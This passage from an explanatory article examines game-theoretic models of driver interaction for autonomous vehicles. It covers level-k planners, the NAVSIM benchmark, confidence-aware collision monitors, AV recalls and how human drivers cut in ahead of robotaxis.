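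Every level is trained to reproduce the path that the recorded person actually drove, whereas in a standard level-k model each level maximises a reward. Ma and colleagues justify this by assuming that the recorded drivers were already best responding to each other. A level-4 output is therefore a more refined prediction of what people do, and has little to do with a person who reasons four steps. The system also does not estimate any particular driver's level, so it has no belief about that level to update.

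NAVSIM, the benchmark in this study, scores four-second driving plans in 12,146 recorded scenes. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. ReWAM's results by level are:

| Level | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLaW (no levels) | 89.1 | |
| Level-1 | 90.03 | +0.9 |
| Level-2 | 90.48 | +0.45 |
| Level-3 | 90.55 | +0.07 |
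| Level-4 | 90.64 | +0.09 |
| Level-5 | 90.64 | 0 |

The level-1 model already achieves about 60% of the improvement over DriveLaW. Ma and colleagues trained every deeper model starting from the level-1 model, so the deeper models also had more training. Training the level-1 model for just as long would show how much of the remaining 0.6 points comes from the additional levels. The last steps add less than 0.1 points each, which may only be variation between training runs. The study does not report that variation. Part of the gain at level-1 may come from giving ReWAM the current positions of other road users from the dataset's annotations, so that it does not have to find them in its camera images.

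ReWAM's lead over DriveLaW is largest in the most interactive 4.6% of scenes, where it scored 88.72 and DriveLaW scored 84.13. But that group has only 553 scenes, and the lead does not rise steadily with interaction across the other groups. It is 1.5 points in scenes without interaction, 1.1 with weak interaction, 0.6 with medium and 1.9 with strong. Ma and colleagues do not break these results down by reasoning level, so it is unclear whether deeper reasoning explains the larger lead in the most interactive scenes.

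In NAVSIM, a non-reactive benchmark that Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, the scoring program moves the ego vehicle along its planned path while the other cars repeat what they did in the recording. Suppose that in the recording, the person driving the ego vehicle waited on a ramp while a driver on the main road kept going. A planner might correctly judge that this driver would have yielded to a firm merge, but if it merges, it collides in NAVSIM because the recorded car keeps its speed. A planner that waits, as the person did, scores well.

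ReWAM's higher score therefore shows that modelling other road users helps it produce plans that fit what they actually did. This is useful, since many collisions come from bad forecasts. But Ma and colleagues present the result as evidence for modelling how drivers influence each other, and the benchmark can test only how other drivers affect the ego vehicle, because none of them respond to it. Testing how the ego vehicle affects them requires a closed-loop test in which the surrounding cars have driver models of their own.

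### Level-k traffic as a test track

Level-k policies can control the surrounding cars in a simulation where the planner drives among them. These policies need to be trained only once. Simulation also helps because road tests are slow. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

Ordinary simulated traffic can be too easy to reveal a controller's weaknesses. Li and colleagues tested two highway controllers among level-0 cars, which never change lanes, and neither violated a safe zone. When they tested the controllers among their mix of level-0, level-1 and level-2 drivers, both failed often. In a typical failure, the test car and another car moved into the middle lane from opposite sides at the same time.

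The Stackelberg controller treats the test car as the leader and the two cars behind it as followers. It chooses the action with the best outcome for the test car if the followers do what is worst for that car. This is more pessimistic than the Stackelberg game described earlier, where followers do what is best for themselves. The decision-tree controller scores every sequence of two actions, assuming that all other cars keep their speed and lane, and picks the one with the highest score.

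Li and colleagues compared them twice, with opposite results:

| | 2016 conference paper | Later journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions available | 5 | 7, including hard braking and hard acceleration |
| Sequences in the decision tree | 25 | 49 |
| What the tree maximises | Distance to the car ahead | The reward function of the simulated drivers |
| Runs per traffic density | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Safer controller | Stackelberg | Decision tree |

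Li, Oyler and colleagues suggested in *Hierarchical Reasoning Game Theory Based Approach for Evaluation and Testing* (2016) that the Stackelberg controller collided less in the first comparison because it treats two other drivers as decision-makers, while the decision tree treats none that way. The later result does not fit this explanation. The decision tree still ignored everyone else's decisions, yet it was both safer and faster, though it needed more computing. Its better scoring rule is a more likely cause. The new decision tree loses 10,000 points for entering another car's safe zone, exactly as the simulated drivers do, while the Stackelberg controller still scores only the distances ahead and behind. Li and colleagues describe their 2016 versions of both controllers as relatively simple, and neither comparison gives much evidence about whether reasoning about other drivers is worthwhile.

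With 20 cars on the road, even the winning decision-tree controller violated a safe zone in 31.8% of its 200-second runs, each covering at most 5.4 km. Li and colleagues then used the simulator to tune two of the controller's settings, which reduced the rate to 27.5%. A car with that record could not go on a real road, but the simulated drivers caused some of the violations, and the number of violations depends on how those drivers behave. A ranking of controllers from such a simulator is more believable than the rates, though the reversal shows that rankings can be fragile too.

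The intersection study compared the planner that estimates levels with a simple rule-based controller, which keeps as far as it can from any car that is within 14 metres and on a conflicting path. The planner that estimates levels did better, but it had access to the simulated drivers' policies, and the 14-metre setting was only a first guess. The study later tuned the distance and found that 11.5 to 13 metres worked best across different kinds of traffic, but it did not repeat the comparison with the tuned rule.

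The tuning also revealed a failure that a designer might not have anticipated. The rule-based car stopped inside the roundabout for a car on its right that was within 14 metres but still had plenty of room. A level-2 car approaching from the left expected the rule-based car to keep moving and drove into it, so in this case a more cautious setting made the rule-based car less safe.

The best distance depends on how the other drivers reason. A setting of 6 to 7.5 metres works well among level-1 cars, because they give way to an aggressive car, but it causes many collisions among level-2 cars. An engineer who tuned the controller only in level-1 traffic would have chosen an aggressive setting and seen good results in simulation.

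## Where do these models fail when a vehicle acts on them?

In most simulations so far, the surrounding cars followed one of the levels in the planner's model. On the road, the vehicle also encounters drivers who are braking for a lorry, looking at a phone or trying to guess what a driverless car will do. A wrong forecast does little harm in a study of recorded traffic, but it can cause a collision if the ego vehicle merges because of it.

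### Certain of the wrong level

The planner uses Bayes' rule to divide its belief among the levels on its list. This only compares the levels with each other and doesn't test whether any of them describes the driver well.

Suppose the ego vehicle is on the ramp and the main-road driver has not noticed it. This driver reacts only to the traffic ahead and slows down in about half of the planner's observations. As before, the planner assumes that a level-1 driver slows 90% of the time and a level-2 driver 10%. Each observation of slowing multiplies the odds of level-1 by nine, and each observation without slowing divides them by nine. After ten observations, the odds return to their starting value only 25% of the time. The other 75% of the time, the planner gives one of the two levels a probability of at least 98.8%, although the driver fits neither. In half of those cases, the planner favors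 level-1, predicts that the driver will yield, and merges. If the driver leaves room only half the time, merging is worth −4 and waiting 0.5.

If the driver slowed six times out of ten, the planner assigns a 98.8% probability to the driver being level-1, even though a coin toss is 18 times more likely than a level-1 driver to produce that sequence. The observations therefore show that the level-1 model fits poorly, but a planner that only compares levels doesn't check for this.

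In a similar case, an empty robotaxi run by the company Zoox collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a problem with cars that creep out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stop. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would pull out, plan a path around that prediction, and then be unable to react in time. Zoox paused its driverless service and had installed new software on all affected vehicles by 17 April. The company does not describe its prediction model, so the crash is evidence about overconfident forecasts in general but only weak evidence about level-k models. Game-theoretic models also had trouble matching creeping at the Waterloo intersection.

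### A driver who has not looked

A level-1 driver gives way because they expect the ego vehicle to go, which assumes they have seen it. Some level-0 rules describe a driver who ignores the ramp, but planners often leave level-0 out of the driver types they consider. The roundabout planner, for example, considers only levels 1 and 2. An inattentive driver who slows for traffic ahead can also look cooperative.

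Even a small share of such drivers matters. Suppose everyone who has seen the ego vehicle yields, and a share ε of drivers have not seen it and hold their speed. With a crash payoff of −C, merging is the better choice only if

ε < 2 / (C + 3).

The limit is 15% for C = 10 but only 0.2%, or one driver in 500, for C = 1,000. If the true share were 0.2%, recordings of 100 merges would most likely contain no such driver.

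Official reports describe automated vehicles that moved into the path of others, though they rarely establish why. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the US road safety regulator (NHTSA) began investigating the self-driving company Avride in May 2026 after 16 crashes. In some of them, Avride's cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. The regulator saw possible signs of "inappropriate assertiveness". In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could merge or change lanes without yielding. The software may have predicted that other drivers would make room, or it may have estimated their positions wrongly.

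Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes 62 cases in which its robotaxis crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections. Some stopped in front of oncoming traffic, where a driver "may not notice or react". No collisions resulted. The causes included unexpected routing changes and mislabelled parked vehicles, so the crossings were not prediction failures. Zoox's remedy was to cross the line less often, which works whether or not the oncoming driver is paying attention.

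### A margin that grows when the model fits badly

A planner can also check how well its model predicts the other driver and become more careful when the predictions are poor. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) does this with a safety monitor that runs alongside an ordinary planner. The planner drives until the two cars come close to a situation where a collision may be unavoidable. The monitor then takes over and steers or brakes to keep the cars out of that situation.

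To find these situations, the monitor solves a game in which the human is trying to crash. For each combination x of the cars' relative position, relative heading and speeds, it calculates

V(x) = max over the ego vehicle's controls, min over the human's controls, of the smallest separation in the next two seconds.

A separation of zero means contact, so x is unsafe if V(x) ≤ 0. If the human may do anything that the car is physically capable of, the unsafe region becomes so large that the ego vehicle often has to abandon a merge for no good reason. Tian and colleagues shrink the region by ruling out movements that a game model considers very unlikely:

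1. Solve two leader-follower games, one with the human as leader and one with the human as follower. In both, the human chooses a trajectory by the logit rule of quantal response, with β in place of λ.
2. Keep a belief over six combinations, made up of the two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20).
3. Update the belief by Bayes' rule from the human's latest movements. If these were unlikely for a leader and for a follower, probability shifts to β = 0.1, at which the human's choices are close to random.
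4. Forecast the human's next two seconds with a mixture of all six models, and drop every trajectory with a probability below 0.001.
5. Take the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining trajectories as the limits of what the human might do.
6. Look up the unsafe region for those limits, which the researchers computed in advance, and take over if the cars have reached its edge.

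A high probability on β = 0.1 means that the game explains this driver's behavior poorly. Few trajectories then fall below the cut-off, so the limits widen and the monitor goes back to guarding against almost anything the driver could do.

Suppose the planner in the merging game adds a third candidate, a driver who slows and yields at random half the time, and starts with a belief of one third in each. After six slowings in ten observations, it is 95% sure that the driver is the random one, puts the chance of a yield at 52%, and waits. But it also becomes slower to trust a real level-1 driver. The ego vehicle now needs to see four slowings in a row before it merges, rather than two, and by then the gap may be gone.

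Tian and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated roundabout merges and highway lane changes, with 20 encounters for each kind of simulated human. The table gives the average number of time steps per encounter in which the monitor was in control.

| Setting | Simulated human | Worst-case monitor | Confidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Plays the leader-follower game | 23.3 | 4.7 |
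| Roundabout | Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout | Distracted, constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway | Plays the leader-follower game | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway | Plays it with errors | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway | Distracted, constant controls | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. When the human roughly followed the game, the ego vehicle's reward was 15 to 28% higher with the confidence-aware monitor than with the worst-case one. With a distracted human, the gain was close to zero because the confidence-aware monitor became almost as cautious as the worst-case one.

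Two further tests, each removing one part of the method, suggest that it needs both. Without β, the monitor relied entirely on the game model, and the ego vehicle collided with the distracted driver in 25% of roundabout encounters. With β but without the game, the monitor used a model in which people ignore the ego vehicle. This made a cooperative driver look unpredictable, and the monitor took over for 24.7 steps, about as long as the worst-case version did.

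However, zero collisions in only 40 encounters with a distracted driver is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 7%. The monitor also detects a poor fit only after the human has done something unlikely, so there is little warning when a driver behaves like a follower for two seconds and then looks down at a phone.

A safety monitor can be more cautious than human drivers even when its predictions are right. Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of cars and checked how often the human drivers had entered the unsafe region. The confidence-aware monitor flagged fewer encounters than the worst-case one, but it still flagged some, as did a version that set its limits using the human's actual future movements. People apparently accept closer encounters than this kind of monitor allows, so an ego vehicle that uses it will sometimes wait where a human would go.

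### Driving next to a car without a driver

Nearly all the fitted models in earlier sections are based on data from human drivers interacting with each other. If drivers behave differently around a car they recognise as autonomous, those models can mispredict their behaviour even if they describe human traffic perfectly.

In the merging game with λ = 0.1, a main-road driver who is certain that the ramp car will merge yields 75% of the time. If drivers learn that autonomous cars always wait, a driver who recognises one expects it to wait, so the advantage of yielding drops from 11 to −2 and the driver yields only 45% of the time. The planner still predicts 75%. Its own caution may have caused this error, because each time the car waits, other drivers learn that they can push ahead.

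There is some evidence that this happens. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used 25,906 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to compare drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo car with drivers who cut in ahead of human drivers in the same scenes.

| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
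| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit the car's caution or have correctly learned that it brakes reliably. A third explanation, based on the last row of the table, is that drivers who cut in ahead of the Waymo car needed less room because they were pulling away from it faster. In 91% of those cut-ins the gap was not closing. The researchers still found a difference (7.51 m against 9.25 m) when they compared cars cut off at similar speeds, but they did not match the cut-ins by how much faster the other driver was going.

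Some of the measurements also look doubtful. The median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 m, which is larger than the median gap on entry. That is impossible if both figures measure the same distance, because the entry is part of the lane change.

A road experiment found no such effect. In *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) report on drives along Maryland freeways in 2019 in a Cadillac that sometimes carried signs identifying it as self-driving. A person was always at the wheel, in some runs with a hands-free driver assistance system switched on. When the car had signs, 30% of passing drivers looked at it for more than two seconds, compared with 3% when it had none. Passing drivers also moved to a lane further from the car more often when it had signs (4.8% against 2.5%). But among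 drivers who moved into its lane ahead of it, 13.5% cut in closely when it had signs and 11.8% when it had none, a difference well within chance.

That result does not rule out an effect, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of five. The experiment also tested how drivers respond to a label more than to a reputation, because few Maryland drivers in 2019 could have known from experience how a self-driving car behaves. Drivers who share the road with such cars every day can learn this.

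Drivers may also adapt to cars that seem too pushy. In the simulated merges of *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant called the human-driven cars normal and the autonomous ones "aggressive, reckless". Every participant who noticed a difference said they drove differently as a result. So a model would need to include both that a car is autonomous and how that particular car drives.

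Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners keep an extra buffer of at least 2 metres and that simulators use separate gap data for autonomous cars. The extra buffer could backfire, because it gives other drivers more room to cut in. Using separate gap data is sensible if the data are reliable.

### Two drivers in two different games

A planner that knows a human driver's preferences exactly can still fail if the human misjudges the planner's preferences. Suppose the ego vehicle's lane is about to end, so waiting has a payoff of −20 for it whatever the other driver does. It should merge, and a main-road driver who knew this would yield. But the main-road driver thinks the ego vehicle would rather wait than merge, even into an open gap, and so holds speed. The ego vehicle merges and they crash, although each chose the best response in the game it thought it was playing.

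In a hypergame model, each player has their own version of the game. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to one human driver among several autonomous cars that exchange plans by radio. Each vehicle has weights for staying on its desired path, keeping its desired speed and avoiding hard manoeuvres. The human knows their own weights but sees the autonomous cars only as types, such as "comfort-oriented", and assumes each car has the average weights of its type.

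The levels of a hypergame count layers of misunderstanding, and differ from the levels in level-k:

- *Level 0.* Everyone plays the same, true game.
- *Level 1.* Each player has their own version and does not know that the versions differ.
- *Level 2.* At least one player knows that they differ. Here it is the autonomous cars.

The autonomous cars therefore start with the game as the human sees it. They look for the weights that would make the human's recorded path the best choice in that game and use them to predict the human's next path. They then plan their own paths with their true weights.

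Chen and colleagues prove that if the autonomous cars know the human's weights, none of them can gain by changing its plan alone. The human could gain by doing so, but by at most L · ε, where ε is the largest difference between a car's true weights and the human's simplified picture of them. If people ignore gains that small, nobody has a reason to change plans. But the proof does not give a value for L, which grows with the square root of the number of autonomous cars, so it does not show that the gain is small enough to ignore.

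In simulated lane changes with three autonomous cars, the method succeeded every time. Without it, the cars used the wrong weights for the human's preferences and did not account for the human playing a different game. Their success rate was low even when the weights were nearly right, which suggests that the human's misunderstanding of the game matters separately from the human's preferences.

The simulated human follows the hypergame model exactly, and the autonomous cars know where the human wants to go and how the human classifies them. With real drivers, that classification is one of the hardest things to find out. In a second test, the cars estimated the weights during the lane change. They learned nothing about the weights in the first 1.2 seconds because the human was not yet reacting to anyone, so any weights would have explained the human's path. A planner may therefore have to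 start an interaction before it can find out how the other driver will respond.

Drivers can correct misunderstandings by signalling with their cars. Siebinga (2024) argues in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* that models of merging should include this communication, because drivers use speed and position to show what they intend. In the example above, the ego vehicle could accelerate early and visibly to give the main-road driver time to notice that it is not driving timidly.

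### Three cars are more than three pairs

Most of the planners described so far handle one other driver, and the computation grows quickly as more are added. If six drivers have seven actions each, a full game has 7⁶ = 117,649 combinations. A common shortcut is to split the game into pairs and solve each pair separately. Six drivers form 15 pairs with 49 combinations each, or 735 in total.

Pairwise models leave out how the other drivers affect each other. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to cross two lanes, with one driver approaching in each. Going is worth 2 if both yield and −10 otherwise, while waiting is worth 0 if both yield and 1 otherwise. As in the merging game, going is better if the chance of success is above about 85%. A pairwise model predicts that each driver yields 90% of the time, so going looks better when each driver is considered alone. But if the two drivers decide independently,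 both yield only 81% of the time, and the ego vehicle should wait. If the second driver always copies the first, both yield 90% of the time, and it should go. The pairwise forecasts are the same in both cases, so a planner cannot use them alone to decide whether to go.

Safety monitors have the same difficulty. The monitor by Tian and colleagues describes two cars with five numbers, and each additional car would add four more. With 20 possible values for each number, adding a third car would increase the table from 3.2 million entries to 512 billion. Engineers could run one monitor per neighbour instead, but a manoeuvre that avoids one car may lead into the unsafe region of another.

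Chen and colleagues reduce computing time by having each autonomous car solve its own part of the game and exchange the results, instead of having one computer solve everything. However, human-driven cars cannot take part in the exchange, and the model includes only one human-driven car. Siebinga says the main limitation of the thesis is that it models only two drivers, who can only accelerate and brake.

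### Crashes that no camera recorded

Recordings contain very few of the encounters in which a wrong forecast is most dangerous. The full Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 104,000 scenes of 9.1 seconds, or about 263 hours. At 50 km/h, the recording car would cover roughly 8,000 miles in that time. At the American average of 2 crashes per million miles, it would have 0.016 crashes. Even with 20 other cars in every scene, the expected number is about a third of a crash.

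Less serious conflicts are also scarce. Alhuraish and colleagues found that the gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, too few to show whether the time to collision differed from that in human traffic.

A model fitted to recordings without crashes has only indirect evidence of how much drivers want to avoid one. In the merging game, drivers with crash payoffs of −10 and −20 could produce the same recordings. The fitted model can then be very accurate in ordinary traffic but badly wrong about the few drivers who will not brake.

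A worst-case monitor avoids part of this problem because a car's physical limits do not depend on crash data. The confidence-aware version brings some of it back by ignoring any trajectory to which the model gives a probability below 0.001. With so few rare encounters on record, nobody can check whether such trajectories occur one time in 1,000 or one in 100.

### Replacing the game with learned drivers

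Some of these failures come from the structure of level-k itself, which has fixed levels, needs a hand-written level-0 rule, and takes a lot of computation to solve for many drivers. Self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, avoids all three problems. Copies of one policy control every car in a simulation and learn at the same time. There is no bottom level, and each copy computes only its own action, however many cars are on the road. The simulated cars can also crash as often as necessary, so training can include many dangerous encounters.

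The policy learned through self-play depends on how the other copies behave, though. The merging game has two equilibria without randomisation, and copies that always merge from the ramp and always yield on the main road would score perfectly against each other. Among human drivers who yield 75% of the time, the same ramp policy earns −1 per merge on average, while waiting earns 0.25. More training against copies would not reveal the problem. The designer still has to choose the reward function, so a wrong crash penalty does as much harm as in a level-k model.

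A policy can learn human conventions from recordings. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish simulators in which one network moves all the cars from those in which each car has its own policy. Both kinds can represent several drivers reacting to each other, which pairwise games leave out. The 2026 comparison by Pham and colleagues found neither side clearly more accurate.

Rahmani and colleagues also list requirements for traffic simulators, including stability over long simulations and what they call counterfactual validity under intervention. The second means that simulated drivers should respond realistically when the ego vehicle does something it did not do in the recording. A model that predicts recorded traffic accurately may still fail this requirement.

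Supporters of explicit models reply that engineers can inspect them and that they extrapolate better than learned models. Lin and Tian note that learned methods sometimes overfit and are hard to interpret. With an explicit game, an engineer can calculate in advance that a planner merges only if the other driver is more than 85% likely to yield, and see which assumption to change if that seems reckless. A reward that penalises collisions also applies on roads where no traffic has been recorded.

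The two advantages of these models, that they are easy to inspect and extrapolate well, are smaller in practice. The level-k highway driver of Albaba and Yildiz is a neural network with roughly 100,000 weights, so only its reward, level-0 rule and training procedure are easy to inspect. A model extrapolates well only if its reward is right, and the reward that Siebinga and colleagues learned from German lane changes was wrong.

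Engineers can combine approaches in one vehicle. The monitor by Tian and colleagues works with any planner, including a learned one, because it needs only the planned path and the positions and speeds of the two cars. In their tests, it prevented every collision even though the planner was built on the wrong assumption that the human would always follow the ego vehicle's lead.
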